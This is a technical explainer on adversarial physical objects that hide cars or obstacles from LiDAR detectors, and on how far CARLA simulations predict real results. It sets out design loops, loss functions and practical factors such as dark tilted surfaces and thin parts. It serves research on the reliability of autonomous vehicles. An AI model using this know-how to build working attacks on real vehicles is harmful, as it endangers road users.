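# From CARLA to the road: how far simulated tests of adversarial LiDAR objects predict physical results

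## How a solid object can hide from a LiDAR detector

LiDAR (light detection and ranging) measures distance with laser light. *Lidar for Autonomous Driving* (Li and Ibanez-Guzman, 2020) reports that most highly automated cars carry a LiDAR sensor, usually with cameras. Software called a detector turns the LiDAR measurements into a list of nearby vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. An adversarial object is a solid object whose shape, material or position makes the detector miss it, miss whatever carries it, or mislabel it. *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection* (Tu, Ren and colleagues, 2020) introduced a setting in which the object sits on the roof of a car and makes the detector miss the whole car.

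Researchers usually design these objects on a computer and test them either in a driving simulator such as CARLA or by inserting them digitally into recorded scans. They build only a few, so it is unclear how well a good score in software predicts a real object's performance in front of a real sensor. That depends a good deal on how the sensor and the detector work.

### What the sensor records

A time-of-flight LiDAR emits a short laser pulse, waits for the reflection, and converts the delay Δt into a range r:

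$$r = \frac{c\,\Delta t}{2n}$$

Here c is the speed of light and n is the refractive index of the air, which is very nearly 1. The 2 is there because the light travels out and back. A pulse that hits a car 15 m away returns after about 100 nanoseconds.

Locating a point in space takes two angles as well as a range. *Global Unifying Intrinsic Calibration for Spinning and Solid-State LiDARs* (2020) describes the spinning design, in which a rotating head carries a column of lasers, each with its own receiver and fixed tilt. The head's position gives the horizontal angle, and the laser's tilt gives the vertical one. The data sheet for Velodyne's *HDL-64E S3*, a 64-laser sensor from a family that much of this research uses, lists 5 to 20 turns a second and about 1.3 million points a second. Velodyne's manual for an earlier version, the *HDL-64E S2 and S2.1 High Definition LiDAR Sensor User's Manual*,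 gives roughly 133,000 points per turn at ten turns a second, or 2,083 per laser.

The resulting set of 3D points is a point cloud. Each point has three coordinates and usually an intensity value, which records how strong the return was.

Some pulses return too weakly to be detected. Li and Ibanez-Guzman explain that the received power falls with the square of the distance. It also depends on the reflectance of the surface, which varies with the material and the angle of the beam. Velodyne quotes a range of 120 m for cars and foliage (reflectivity of about 0.80) but only 50 m for pavement (about 0.10). A dark or steeply tilted surface can therefore leave a hole in the point cloud even when a laser beam hits it.

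### From points to boxes

The detector is a neural network that takes a point cloud and returns a list of boxes. Each box has a position, a size, a heading, a class such as "car", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The network first produces many overlapping candidate boxes, called proposals, and scores each one. Later steps discard low-scoring proposals and duplicates. To hide a car, an attacker has to lower the score of every reasonable proposal for it, because the car is detected if even one remains.

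Detectors differ in how they take in the points:

- Point-based detectors, such as PointRCNN, compute features directly from the raw coordinates of each point and its neighbours.
- Voxel-based detectors, such as SECOND, first sort the points into a regular grid of small 3D cells (voxels) and then process the cells; PointPillars, a close relative, uses vertical columns.
- Mixed detectors, such as PV-RCNN, extract features from both the raw points and the cells.

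Point-based detectors keep precise locations but need more computation, and voxel-based methods have become the mainstream, according to *PointLAM* (2026). PIXOR, one of the detectors that Tu and colleagues attacked, records only whether each cell contains a point. Moving a point by a centimetre inside its cell changes PointRCNN's input but not PIXOR's. An object that depends on fine displacements may therefore work against one detector and fail against another, even in simulation.

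### Editing points, firing lasers, placing objects

Attackers can feed a LiDAR detector misleading data in three quite different ways, which researchers sometimes group together as attacks on LiDAR.

An attacker can edit the recorded points without changing the physical scene. *Integrated Simulation Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Anagnostopoulos, Kapsali and colleagues, 2025) presents simulation software that shifts points by small amounts, deletes the points that matter most to the detector, or adds new ones. These edits are useful for finding weaknesses in a network, but an attacker needs access to the data between the sensor and the detector to make them.

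An attacker can also spoof the sensor by firing lasers at it. *ATLAS* (2026) assumes a roadside device that emits pulses in step with the sensor to create false points or suppress real ones, up to thousands per frame. The device needs careful timing but no access to the detector. Tu and colleagues note that it is hard to keep the false points consistent while the sensor moves.

The third way is to place a solid object in the scene. In their survey *Navigating Threats*, Guesmi and Shafique (2024) count both spoofing and objects as physical attacks, in contrast to digital editing. The two differ greatly in practice, because an object needs no electronics or aiming during the attack, and the sensor scans it as it scans everything else.

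An object can only produce points that the sensor could record. Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds under the Principle of LiDARs*, state this constraint in two parts. Every point lies on one of the sensor's laser rays, and each ray yields at most one point. The second part holds for the strongest-return setting, which they report as the usual one on autonomous vehicles, though the HDL-64E S3 also has a dual-return mode. The sensor sets the directions of the rays, so the object controls only the distance at which each beam first meets a surface and whether enough light comes back.

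If a digital attack moves a point 5 cm upwards, the new position probably lies between two beams, where no surface could produce a point. Yang and colleagues avoid this by changing only the distance of each false point along a fixed ray. However, their points are meant for laser injection and can float in the air above a car. A solid object must also have a connected surface and something to support it, and it blocks beams that would otherwise reach the things behind it.

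### The design loop

Most designs start from a mesh, a surface made of vertices and the flat triangles that join them. Tu and colleagues begin with a sphere of 162 vertices and 320 triangles, and their procedure is typical:

1. Place the mesh in a recorded scene, in their case on the roof of a car.
2. Cast rays at the same angular spacing as the real sensor and compute where each one meets the mesh.
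3. Add those hits to the recorded point cloud and run the detector on the result.
4. Compute a loss, a number that is high while the detector still finds the car.
5. Move the vertices so as to lower the loss, within limits on size and smoothness, and repeat over many scenes.

Step 2 is ray casting. For each ray and each triangle, the computer finds where the ray crosses the triangle's plane and checks whether that point lies inside the triangle. It then keeps the nearest hit for each ray. As long as a ray stays inside one triangle, the hit distance changes smoothly as the vertices move, so the computer can use the gradient to work out which way to move each vertex. This fails at the object's outline, where a small movement can make a point appear or vanish and the gradient does not capture the change.

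Tu and colleagues also take a shortcut in step 3 by using the union of the new and original points. This keeps any recorded points behind the object, which a solid body would have hidden. It causes no error for a roof object with only sky behind it, but if there is a wall or another vehicle behind it, some rays would end up with two points.

Step 5 depends on what the designer knows about the detector. In a white-box attack, the designer has the detector's internal parameters and can follow the gradient from the loss back to the vertices. Black-box attacks lack this access and can work in different ways. Tu and colleagues keep a population of meshes, score each by querying the detector, and breed new candidates from the better ones. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection*, take gradients from a substitute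 detector and accept a step only if it also lowers the loss on the target detector.

Cheng and colleagues also give the problem a general form that covers most of the earlier work. With their sum over scenes written as an average, the designer looks for the mesh M that solves

$$\min_{M}\; \mathbb{E}_{P\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\mathcal{L}\big(f,\,G(P,M,t)\big)\right] + \lambda\,\phi(M)$$

where the symbols have the following meanings:

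- P is a point cloud, and 𝒟 is the collection of scenes from which it comes.
- M is the mesh, with vertices $v_i$, and t is its pose, meaning its position and orientation.
- G is the function that inserts the mesh into the scene by ray casting and returns the changed point cloud.
- f is the detector.
- ℒ is the misdetection loss, which falls as the detector loses the target.
- φ(M) is a penalty on rough surfaces, and λ is the weight that this penalty receives.

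𝔼 averages over scenes, so one object has to work across many cars and backgrounds. Some designers also average over poses.

For the misdetection loss, Tu and colleagues use

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{(y,s)} \mathrm{IoU}(y^*, y)\,\log(1-s)$$

The sum runs over the proposals y that have a confidence s above 0.1 and overlap the true box y* by more than 0.1, where overlap is measured by IoU on a scale from 0 to 1. A proposal with an overlap of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.9 contributes about 1.84. If the object lowers that confidence to 0.1, the contribution drops to about 0.08. Boxes that fit the car well and have high confidence therefore dominate the sum, and the optimiser works on those first.

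The smoothness penalty is the Laplacian loss:

$$\phi(M) = \sum_i \Big\| v_i - \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j\in N(i)} v_j \Big\|^2$$

N(i) is the set of vertices joined to vertex i by an edge. The formula measures how far each vertex is from the average position of its neighbours, so it penalises spikes more than gentle curves. The size of the mesh and how far it may move also have hard limits.

A mesh that is smooth and within the size limit may still not be buildable. Cheng and colleagues say that these constraints do not capture physical feasibility well. A smooth mesh can pass through itself, and its parts can be too thin to print or to survive the wind on a car roof. The smoothness penalty φ also depends on scale. Halving the size of a mesh divides φ by four, although the shape is just as smooth.

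### How few beams hit the object

The rays spread out, so the gap between neighbouring hits grows with distance. On a surface that faces the sensor, the gap is about r·tan θ, where r is the distance and θ is the angle between two neighbouring beams. The HDL-64E S3 has a stated vertical resolution of 0.4 degrees, which gives a vertical gap of about 10 cm at 15 m and 21 cm at 30 m. An object 50 cm tall therefore gets four or five scan lines at 15 m and two or three at 30 m.

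Horizontally the hits are closer together, 0.1728 degrees apart at ten turns a second. For a flat square panel 50 cm on a side the arithmetic works out as follows:

| Distance | Gap between lines | Lines on the panel | Gap along a line | Points on the panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m | 10 cm | 4 or 5 | 4.5 cm | about 53 |
| 30 m | 21 cm | 2 or 3 | 9 cm | about 13 |
| 60 m | 42 cm | 1 or 2 | 18 cm | about 3 |

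Doubling an object's distance from the sensor leaves a quarter of the points on it. Even at 15 m, a mesh with 162 vertices, scaled to half a metre, would have more vertices than the sensor records hits. Much of the optimiser's change to the surface must then fall between the beams, and which details the beams hit depends on the exact height of the object.

The 0.4-degree spacing is a rounded average. According to the Velodyne manual, the upper 32 lasers in the S2 version of the sensor are a third of a degree apart and the lower 32 are half a degree apart. The upper lasers are the ones that reach car roofs at a distance, so a roof object at 15 m would get five or six scan lines. A simulation that spaces all beams evenly will misplace them by a centimetre or more at this range.

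### What counts as success

Intersection over union (IoU) is the volume that two boxes share divided by the total volume they cover. It ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes. Researchers often count a car detection as correct only if its IoU with the true box is at least 0.7.

Under the 0.7 IoU threshold, a detection can count as a miss even when the detector reports a car less than a metre from its true position. If a predicted box of exactly the right size for a 4 m car slides forward by 71 cm, its IoU falls to 0.7, and any further shift makes it a miss. An object that only displaces the box can therefore get the same score as one that makes the car disappear.

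The result also depends on whether the boxes are compared in 3D or from above, in bird's-eye view (BEV). If the predicted box for a car 4 m long, 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m high is shifted 30 cm lengthwise, 10 cm sideways and 10 cm vertically, the overlap is about 0.78 in BEV and 0.69 in 3D. With a threshold of 0.7, the same prediction counts as a hit in BEV but a miss in 3D.

Average precision (AP) summarises a detector's performance over all confidence thresholds. As the threshold falls, the detector finds more of the real cars (higher recall) but also reports more cars that do not exist (lower precision). AP is the precision averaged over recall levels at one fixed IoU, and mAP is the mean of AP scores, usually over several object classes.

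Attack success rate (ASR) has no single definition:

- For Tu and colleagues it is the share of vehicles that the detector found before the attack and missed afterwards, at an IoU of 0.7.
- For Yang and colleagues it is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts.
- For Cheng and colleagues it is the relative loss of precision, $(p_o - p_a)/p_o$, where $p_o$ is the mAP without the object and $p_a$ the mAP with it.

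If the mAP falls from 80 to 40, the last formula gives 50%. This does not mean that the detector missed half of the cars, because mAP also changes when false boxes appear or when confidence scores change their order. A rate of 50% in two studies may therefore describe rather different events, and ranking attacks across papers by ASR is close to meaningless unless somebody has recomputed the scores.

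None of the three definitions subtracts the effect of an ordinary object of the same size, either. Training data rarely includes cars with large objects on their roofs, so even a plain box or ball may cause detection errors. To find out what the adversarial shape adds, a study has to test a control object in the same way.

### KITTI and CARLA

KITTI, a common source of scenes for these tests, is a public dataset of real drives, with point clouds from a Velodyne HDL-64E and 3D boxes for the objects visible to the front camera. Researchers use it both to train detectors and to test attacks on them. Its scans contain real noise and gaps, but they are fixed recordings, so researchers have to add objects by ray casting, and the car that made the recording cannot react to them. Researchers also tend to exclude sparse targets. Tu and colleagues discarded all cars with fewer than ten points, which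 left 6,864 vehicles for training and 6,544 for validation, so their scores don't cover those sparse cars.

CARLA is a driving simulator that renders streets, vehicles and weather and produces artificial camera, radar and LiDAR data as a simulated car drives through them. The user chooses the sensors and the traffic and can run the same scene repeatedly, with and without the adversarial object, from any distance. However, CARLA computes the whole point cloud, including the returns from the road and the other cars, with a simplified model of a real LiDAR. Researchers can also test a detector trained on KITTI's real recordings on KITTI-CARLA, a dataset of CARLA scans in the style of KITTI.

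### Where a simulated result can fail

There are five stages between a score in software and a real car that fails to brake, and the result can go wrong at any of them.

The first differences from the simulation arise in fabrication, because a printer or workshop limits the object's size and detail, and the finished surface has a colour and texture that the mesh lacked. Somebody then has to mount the object on a roof. Tu and colleagues hold the mesh in a fixed pose relative to the centre of the roof and let the optimiser shift it by at most 10 cm horizontally, with no vertical offset. Real roofs curve, straps slip, and the car carrying the LiDAR may approach from an angle the designer did not consider. Scan lines are about 10 cm apart at 15 m, so a 5 cm error in height shifts where each line hits the object by half the gap between lines.

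At the sensing stage, a real LiDAR adds noise to the ranges and loses some returns. It also reports intensity, which many designs leave out. Cheng and colleagues set intensity to zero for all points, and Tu and colleagues use versions of the detectors that do not take it as input. A vehicle whose detector does use intensity therefore has information that the designer did not try to falsify.

The detector on the vehicle may also differ from the one used to design the object. It may have a different architecture or training data, and it may combine LiDAR with camera images that could clearly show the object and the car beneath it.

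The last stage is the driving system. Guesmi and Shafique divide it into perception, localisation, planning and control, and the later modules act on other inputs besides the detector's output. At ten scans a second, a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 m during one missed frame, a gap that software that tracks objects over time can bridge. An attack that hides an object in every other frame has the same success rate per frame as one that hides it for five unbroken seconds out of ten, but in the first case the car may well brake in time, while in the second it travels about 70 m without detecting the object.

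## What CARLA's simulated LiDAR leaves out

A simulated result can fail at several stages, and sensing is the easiest to examine in CARLA because the simulator's source code is public. Two C++ files, totaling about 500 lines, implement most of the simulated LiDAR. *RayCastSemanticLidar.cpp* aims the lasers and traces their paths, and *RayCastLidar.cpp* gives each hit an intensity and adds noise. Neither file models surface material, and the laser paths have no width.

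### One simulated scan

CARLA builds a scan in seven steps:

1. It spreads the lasers, or channels, evenly between the top and the bottom of the field of view.
2. It works out how far the sensor head turns during one time step of the simulation and how many shots each laser fires in that time, and it spaces those shots evenly as well.
3. It discards a fixed share of the shots at random, before computing anything for them.
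4. For each remaining shot, it follows a straight line out to the maximum range and takes the first surface on that line. If the line meets nothing, there is no point.
5. It computes an intensity from the distance.
6. It moves the point forwards or backwards along the line by a random amount from a normal distribution.
7. It discards some of the weaker points at random.

The user can change the numbers in this procedure. CARLA's *Sensors reference*, in an edition from around version 0.9.12, lists these defaults:

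| Setting | Default |
|---|---|
| Lasers | 32 |
| Vertical field of view | from 10° above to 30° below the horizontal |
| Maximum range | 10 m |
| Points per second, before thinning | 56,000 |
| Turns per second | 10 |
| Share of shots lost in step 3 | 45% |
| Attenuation in air | 0.004 per metre |
| Intensity above which step 7 has no effect | 0.8 |
| Chance of loss in step 7 at zero intensity | 40% |
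| Standard deviation of the range noise | 0 |

The attenuation and the three thinning values are the same in the current source file, CARLA's *LidarDescription.h*.

These defaults describe a far coarser sensor than the 64-laser Velodyne that recorded KITTI. Neighbouring lasers are 1.29 degrees apart, and neighbouring shots from one laser are 2.06 degrees apart. A flat panel 50 cm square facing the sensor at 10 m would keep 1.7 points on average, compared with about 119 from the Velodyne, and a car at 15 m would produce no points. Anyone who tests a car detector in CARLA therefore has to change the settings, so "CARLA's LiDAR" can refer to very different sensors in two papers.

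The random thinning in step 3 is easy to overlook. If a researcher copies the Velodyne's lasers, angles and point rate but leaves the thinning at 45%, every car loses nearly half its points. A detector trained on full scans will then probably find fewer cars, with or without an adversarial object. Cars left just above the detection threshold are the easiest to hide, so the attack would look stronger than it is.

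That last step and the other directions of bias below are inferences from the code and the physics of LiDAR, not measurements.

### Intensity without material or angle

The formula in step 5 is

$$I = e^{-a d}$$

where d is the distance from the sensor to the surface and a is the attenuation coefficient of the air. Intensity in CARLA therefore depends on distance alone. The tracing code even switches off the option that would return the surface's physical material.

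CARLA also has a semantic LiDAR, which outputs the cosine of the angle at which each ray meets the surface, along with the object's identity and class, but no intensity. A researcher could compute a more realistic intensity from the distance, the angle and a table of reflectivities, but would also need a measured reflectivity for the adversarial object.

For a matt surface that fills the beam, a simple physical model gives the received power as

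$$P \propto \frac{\rho\,\cos\alpha}{d^2}$$

where ρ is the reflectivity and α is the angle between the beam and the perpendicular to the surface. Take two matt panels 15 m away. One has a reflectivity of 0.8 and faces the sensor, and the other has a reflectivity of 0.1 and leans away by 60 degrees. The first sends back 16 times as much light, but in CARLA both have an intensity of 0.94. If both panels move to 30 m, the real power falls by three quarters and CARLA's intensity by 6%.

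Step 7 is supposed to account for weak returns. With the default settings, the probability that a point survives it is

$$p = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } I > 0.8 \\ 0.6 + 0.5\,I & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The intensity stays above 0.8 out to 56 m, so the step removes no points closer than that. At 100 m it removes between 6% and 7% of the points. Within 56 m, all of the simulated loss comes from step 3, which removes points from a black tyre and a white door at the same rate.

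A real sensor loses points mostly on certain surfaces, such as dark ones tilted away from it. By the formula for P, a dark surface with the 50 m range that Velodyne gives for pavement would stop returning points beyond about 35 m if it were tilted away by 60 degrees, and beyond about 21 m at 80 degrees. An adversarial mesh usually has facets at many angles, so if the finished object is dark, its steeply tilted facets may return nothing at distances where CARLA still produces points on them.

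The simulation probably overstates how well an attack that works through shape would perform, because the detector receives more of the intended shape than it would on the road. It underestimates objects whose surfaces absorb or deflect the laser light. CARLA gives such an object ordinary points, so the test would show little or no effect from the material. A black car also returns less light than a white one and may be easier to hide, but CARLA's cars are all equally reflective.

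CARLA's intensity values are also a problem for detectors that take intensity as an input. Everything within 50 m has an intensity between 0.82 and 1, including tyres and number plates. A detector trained on real intensities has never had input like this, so it may miss cars for reasons unrelated to the object on the roof. Detectors that ignore intensity, such as those Tu and colleagues attacked, avoid this problem.

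### The mesh that the rays hit

CARLA runs on Unreal Engine, a game engine, and its LiDAR code turns on an option called complex tracing, which tests each ray against the individual triangles of an object's mesh. Games often test collisions against a simpler shape around the object instead, because testing the detailed surface takes longer.

For vehicles, though, these triangles belong to a separate mesh for LiDAR and radar, according to CARLA's *Add a new vehicle*. This mesh is slightly finer than the one for physical collisions, but coarser than the visible body to save computing time. *Generate detailed colliders*, an older CARLA tutorial on making such meshes, asks modellers to follow the shape of wheels, roofs and mudguards quite accurately and warns that simple cubes are not enough.

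An adversarial object that a researcher imports as a separate prop would normally keep its own triangles, so the simulation puts an exact object on a simplified car. The simplified car could be easier or harder to detect than a real one of the same model, and there is no general way to tell which. The detection rate for the car without the object, measured in the same simulator and from the same positions, at least provides a baseline for the attack.

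The object's import settings also need checking. If the rays hit a convex shell instead of the mesh, the shell fills in every hollow, and the test measures a different shape from the one the optimiser produced.

### Edges, glass and shiny surfaces

CARLA traces each laser beam as a line with no width and always reports the nearest surface on that line. A real beam widens as it travels; one that spreads by 2 milliradians, for example, is about 3 cm across at 15 m. At the outline of an object, part of the beam hits the object and the rest continues to whatever is behind it. Depending on its electronics and settings, a real sensor may then report the nearer surface, the farther one, both, or a false point between them.

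This matters more when the object's parts are thin. At 15 m, where the Velodyne's hits are 4.5 cm apart, about one in nine of the beams that touch a panel 50 cm wide also touches the background beside it. For a fin 6 cm wide, two in three do. CARLA therefore probably overstates how reliably a design with fins, spikes or holes can place points in the intended positions. The real attack may not always be weaker, though, because false points between the object and the background could also cause detection errors.

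The choice of return also matters only if the beam has width. TIER IV's driving simulator, AWSIM, lets users choose between the first, last and strongest returns and simulate the spread of the beam. According to its documentation, both returns in a dual-return mode are the same point without this spread. CARLA has neither feature. If a real sensor keeps only the strongest return and a dark object stands in front of a light-coloured van, a beam that hits the object's edge may give a point on the van, whereas CARLA's simulated sensor would put that point on the object.

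CARLA also assumes that light comes straight back from the first surface it hits, which is not always true of glass and mirrors. Part of a real beam passes through a car window and may return from the seats. In CARLA, a window is either a solid surface or an opening, depending on its mesh. A polished surface can reflect a real beam away so that nothing returns. It can also reflect the beam onto a second surface, from which light returns along the same path. The sensor then records a point behind the mirror, at the total distance from the sensor to the mirror to the second surface. CARLA puts an ordinary point on the mirror. It cannot reproduce an attack that relies on these effects unless somebody rewrites the sensor.

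### Laser angles and movement

The even spacing in step 1 also differs from that of the Velodyne S2, whose upper lasers are closer together than its lower ones. If its 64 lasers were spread evenly over the same field of view, they would be about 0.42 degrees apart. A roof object 50 cm tall and 15 m away would therefore get, on average, 4.5 scan lines in CARLA and 5.7 on the real sensor.

The simulated object has about a fifth fewer laser lines to influence the detector with, but the car's roof and windows also have fewer, which makes the car easier to miss, so the net effect is unclear. The height at which each line crosses the object certainly changes, and an optimiser can exploit those heights. CARLA computes the laser angles from a formula and has no setting for a table of real ones. A user could approximate the real angles by mounting two simulated 32-laser sensors at the same point,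 one for each half of the Velodyne.

Real lasers also deviate a little from their nominal angles. CARLA's documentation describes its sensor as having "perfect angular positioning, but noisy distance measurement", and the distance noise is off by default. In a validation paper for its DRIVE Sim simulator, NVIDIA compared each simulated laser's direction and firing time with the sensor's specification and described optional random errors in each laser's angle. An angular error of 0.05 degrees moves a hit by 1.3 cm at 15 m. A design that works only for exact beam positions would fail under errors of this size but could still score well in CARLA.

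CARLA also simplifies movement during a scan by holding the scene and the sensor still for each time step. If a step lasts a tenth of a second and the sensor rotates ten times a second, the whole scan shows a single instant. A real sensor moves with its car as it rotates, so it measures objects on different sides of the car from different positions.

For a small object, leaving out the distortion caused by motion during a scan makes almost no difference. A 50 cm object at 15 m spans less than two degrees of the sensor's rotation, so the sensor passes over it in about half a millisecond. Even at a relative speed of 50 km/h, the object moves only 7 mm in that time. At the same distance and speed, scanning the rear of a car 1.8 m wide takes about two milliseconds, and the distortion stays below 3 cm. This is probably one of the least important differences between CARLA and a real sensor for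 adversarial objects. A user who wants to include the distortion can run the simulation at a hundred steps per second, so that each step covers 36 degrees, and join the slices.

### Rain and fog

CARLA can add rain or fog to camera images, but neither LiDAR file contains a weather setting, so the user has to imitate bad weather by raising the attenuation coefficient by hand. Raising it to 0.02 per metre, five times the default, makes step 7 remove 3% of the points at 15 m and 13% at 30 m. With the other settings at their defaults, this step never removes more than 40% of the points, however high the coefficient.

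Real droplets also reflect light, which can add points in the air in front of an object, and water changes how surfaces reflect. CARLA's LiDAR simulates neither effect, so a test in simulated rain is very weak evidence of whether an adversarial object works in real rain. Simulated rain also distorts tests of vehicles that combine LiDAR with cameras, because it degrades the camera images but not the point cloud.

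### What the recent releases changed

The last two releases focused on other things. *CARLA 0.10.0 Release with Unreal Engine 5.5!* (MattRoweEAIF, 2024) describes a move to a newer game engine with better camera images, along with remodelled vehicles. The new vehicles may have new ray-cast meshes, so scores from the two engine versions may not be comparable.

Version 0.9.16 followed in September 2025 on the older engine and was still the newest release on CARLA's website in April 2026. *CARLA 0.9.16 Release* (MattRoweEAIF, 2025) lists a tool that restyles simulated video, direct support for the robotics software ROS 2, left-hand traffic and wheelchair users, but no change to the LiDAR model. The source code with a 2026 copyright date can publish LiDAR data in a format for Autoware, an open-source driving system, but the intensity formula still uses only distance.

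The addition with the most potential is NuRec, a set of NVIDIA models and services. According to CARLA's documentation, NuRec converts recorded camera and LiDAR data into 3D scenes that developers can alter, including by adding synthetic objects. Copies of real streets could therefore replace CARLA's artist-made ones. The release announcement describes new camera views of these scenes but does not mention simulated LiDAR output, so it gives no reason to expect more realistic returns from an adversarial object.

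### The gap for ordinary traffic

Research on the difference between simulated and real scans, called the domain gap or domain shift, has mostly covered ordinary cars and pedestrians. The gap usually shows up as a drop in performance when a detector trained on one kind of data is tested on the other. Several works attribute such a gap to handmade simulators. One of them, *AdaSplats* (2022), presents a method for building simulated scenes from real scans and lists CARLA among the handmade simulators. According to *AdaSplats*, adapting the data or the network can narrow the gap but does not eliminate it.

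*Quantifying the LiDAR Sim-to-Real Domain Shift* (2023) pairs real recordings with simulations of the same scenarios, so the differences between the two datasets come mainly from how the simulator models surfaces and the sensor. A simple comparison of CARLA with KITTI cannot isolate these causes, because the streets, cars and traffic also differ. The study compares 3D object detectors on the two datasets, then the points on individual targets. Simple changes to the virtual sensor, such as added noise, improved the detectors' performance and reduced the shift. This makes CARLA's default of zero range noise hard to defend in a test meant to predict physical results.

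*LiDARsim* (2020) attributes the gap to artist-made environments with too little variety and to simplified physics that leaves out reflectivity and the angle of the beam. It builds its own simulation from real-world data and claims a very small domain gap as a result. That claim is the developers' assessment of their own system on driving scenes, and it doesn't establish how well the system would simulate an object that nobody had recorded.

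Any simulator trained on real scans can learn from thousands of examples how often a windscreen or a tyre fails to return a beam. It has no examples of a newly designed object in an unusual material, so it has to extrapolate. The domain gap could therefore be large for the object under test even if it is tiny for traffic.

Better reconstruction also requires choosing how to represent surfaces. AdaSplats covers a recorded point cloud with small flat patches that simulated rays can hit. An earlier approach, which *AdaSplats* criticises, divides the scene into volumes that let some beams through. This suits things like foliage, where a beam may pass between the leaves, but it blurs solid surfaces and needs too much computation for real-time use. Blurred surfaces would be a serious drawback for an adversarial object whose effect depends on a few centimetres of shape.

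Even a reliable measure of the domain gap could not be used directly to correct attack scores. Suppose a detector finds 90 out of 100 cars on the road and 70 out of 100 in simulation, and an object hides 20 of the detected cars in each setting. Measured as the share of detected cars that disappear, the attack succeeds 29% of the time in simulation and 22% on the road. The object hides the same number of cars in both settings, so the difference comes entirely from the detector finding fewer cars in simulation without the object. In practice the object's effect would also differ between settings, and a single success rate cannot separate that difference from the difference in the detector's baseline.

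### Rendering an object into a real scan

Designers can avoid much of this by keeping the real scene and simulating only the object. For each laser ray i, they compute the distance at which it would hit the object and compare it with the distance in the recording:

$$d_i = \min\left(d_i^{\text{real}},\; d_i^{\text{object}}\right)$$

The nearer surface wins, which avoids the doubled points that Tu and colleagues' shortcut can leave.

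The recording already reflects the car's real paint, glass and shape, the actual laser angles, and the noise and gaps of a working sensor. None of these has to be modeled, so using the recording avoids the errors caused by CARLA's simplified vehicles and its uniform treatment of background materials.

The errors on the object itself remain. Its rendered points usually have no missing returns or mixed edges, and the formula treats it as an opaque surface that always returns enough light. A real black object could block a beam and return nothing, leaving a hole where the formula puts a point. The merged scan may also contain a perfectly smooth object on top of a noisy car, and a detector could respond to this contrast, which would not exist on the road. Adding range noise to the object's points is an easy partial remedy.

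Many of the rays that would hit a roof object went into the sky during the recording and left no point, so the designer has to reconstruct their directions from the sensor's calibration. Using only the rays that have recorded points may leave most of the object out of the simulated scan.

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested this kind of merging on a moving vehicle. They drove a small model car around two indoor tracks with a camera and a depth sensor that had a range of up to 5 m. The car had to stay in its lane and avoid ordinary obstacles, under two kinds of driving software. Across hundreds of tests, they compared four arrangements:

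| Arrangement | Vehicle | Sensor data |
|---|---|---|
| Full simulation | simulated | simulated |
| Vehicle in the loop | real | simulated |
| Mixed reality | real | real, with simulated obstacles merged in |
| Real-world test | real | real |

The mixed-reality tests merged real and simulated depth data by keeping the nearer value at each pixel. The merging ran live at 50 frames a second, so the car could react to a simulated obstacle.

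Mixed reality came closest to the real-world tests and reproduced their failures better than the two setups with fully simulated sensor data. Lambertenghi and colleagues also found that errors in the sensor data changed the car's behaviour more than errors in the simulated vehicle's movement did. This supports using real scans wherever possible. But the evidence is indirect for adversarial objects, because the study used a different simulator from CARLA, a depth sensor rather than a spinning LiDAR, and ordinary obstacles, whose effect does not depend on a few precisely placed points.

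The errors that remain after merging involve the object itself, so measuring them requires a physical copy. A researcher can build the object, scan it at a known position, and render its mesh into a scan of the same scene taken without the object. Any difference between the two point clouds comes from fabrication, placement, or the simulation of the object's own returns.

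## LiDAR-Adv, a printed object scanned from a moving car

Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, optimised an object in software, 3D-printed it at full size, put it on a road and drove past it with a LiDAR on the car. They called their method LiDAR-Adv and believed that nobody had attacked LiDAR detection with adversarial objects before. Unlike Tu and colleagues' roof objects, which hide the car beneath them, this object stands on the road and hides only itself, so the danger is that a car will drive into it.

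The target was the detector in version 2.0 of Apollo, an open-source driving platform from the Chinese company Baidu, whose research arm took part in the study. Apollo has since replaced that detector, so the results apply to an old system.

### Apollo's detector, then and now

Apollo's *3D Obstacle Perception* describes the old detector, CNNSeg, which works in six steps:

1. A map filter marks the points that lie on roads and junctions.
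2. The software divides the area around the car into a grid of 512 by 512 cells, seen from above and reaching 60 m from the sensor. Each cell is about 23 cm wide.
3. For each cell it computes eight numbers: the greatest height, the mean height, the intensity of the highest point, the mean intensity, the number of points, the direction and distance of the cell, and whether the cell contains anything.
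4. A neural network uses these numbers to predict several values for each cell. They include objectness, the probability that the cell belongs to an obstacle, and positiveness, which serves as a confidence score.
5. The software groups neighbouring cells that have an objectness of at least 0.5. It drops groups with an average positiveness below 0.1 or with too few points.
6. It draws a box around each remaining group, and a tracker links the boxes from one scan to the next.

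An object 50 cm wide covers only three or four cells in each direction. To hide it, the attacker has to push the average positiveness below 0.1 or the objectness of its cells below 0.5.

CNNSeg remained the default for a long time. According to Apollo's *Releases*, Apollo added a detector based on PointPillars in version 6.0, a variant called Mask-Pillars in version 7.0, and CenterPoint in version 8.0, which became the default in version 9.0. *Center Based 3D Object Detection and Tracking* (Yin, 2021) describes CenterPoint as a network that first finds the centres of objects, then estimates their size, orientation and velocity, and refines those estimates in a second stage.

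Version 10.0 followed in December 2024, as Gopal (2024) reported in *Baidu Apollo Open Platform upgraded to version 10.0*. The notes for versions 10.0 and 11.0 in Apollo's *Release 11.0* list no new default LiDAR detector. CNNSeg is still an option, according to the third-party guide *Perception 感知模块*. LiDAR-Adv works by lowering CNNSeg's positiveness values, so an attacker would have to set up the optimisation again for CenterPoint. The 2019 results do not show how well that would work.

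### Beam directions from a real scan

To simulate a scan of the object, Cao and colleagues needed to know where the laser beams point. They took the directions from a recording of a real road. With the sensor at the origin, a recorded point p gives the direction

$$r = \frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert}$$

They then rendered the object into the same recording, keeping the nearer surface along each ray.

LiDAR-Adv uses recorded beam directions rather than those in a data sheet because a data sheet may leave out the noise and fluctuations of a real sensor. The formula preserves small irregularities in the beam angles but discards the measured distances and any error in them, so the simulated points lie exactly on the mesh. Beams that returned nothing during the recording are also missing from the simulation. This matters less for a low object than for one on a roof, because most beams that hit a low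 object would otherwise have hit the road behind it.

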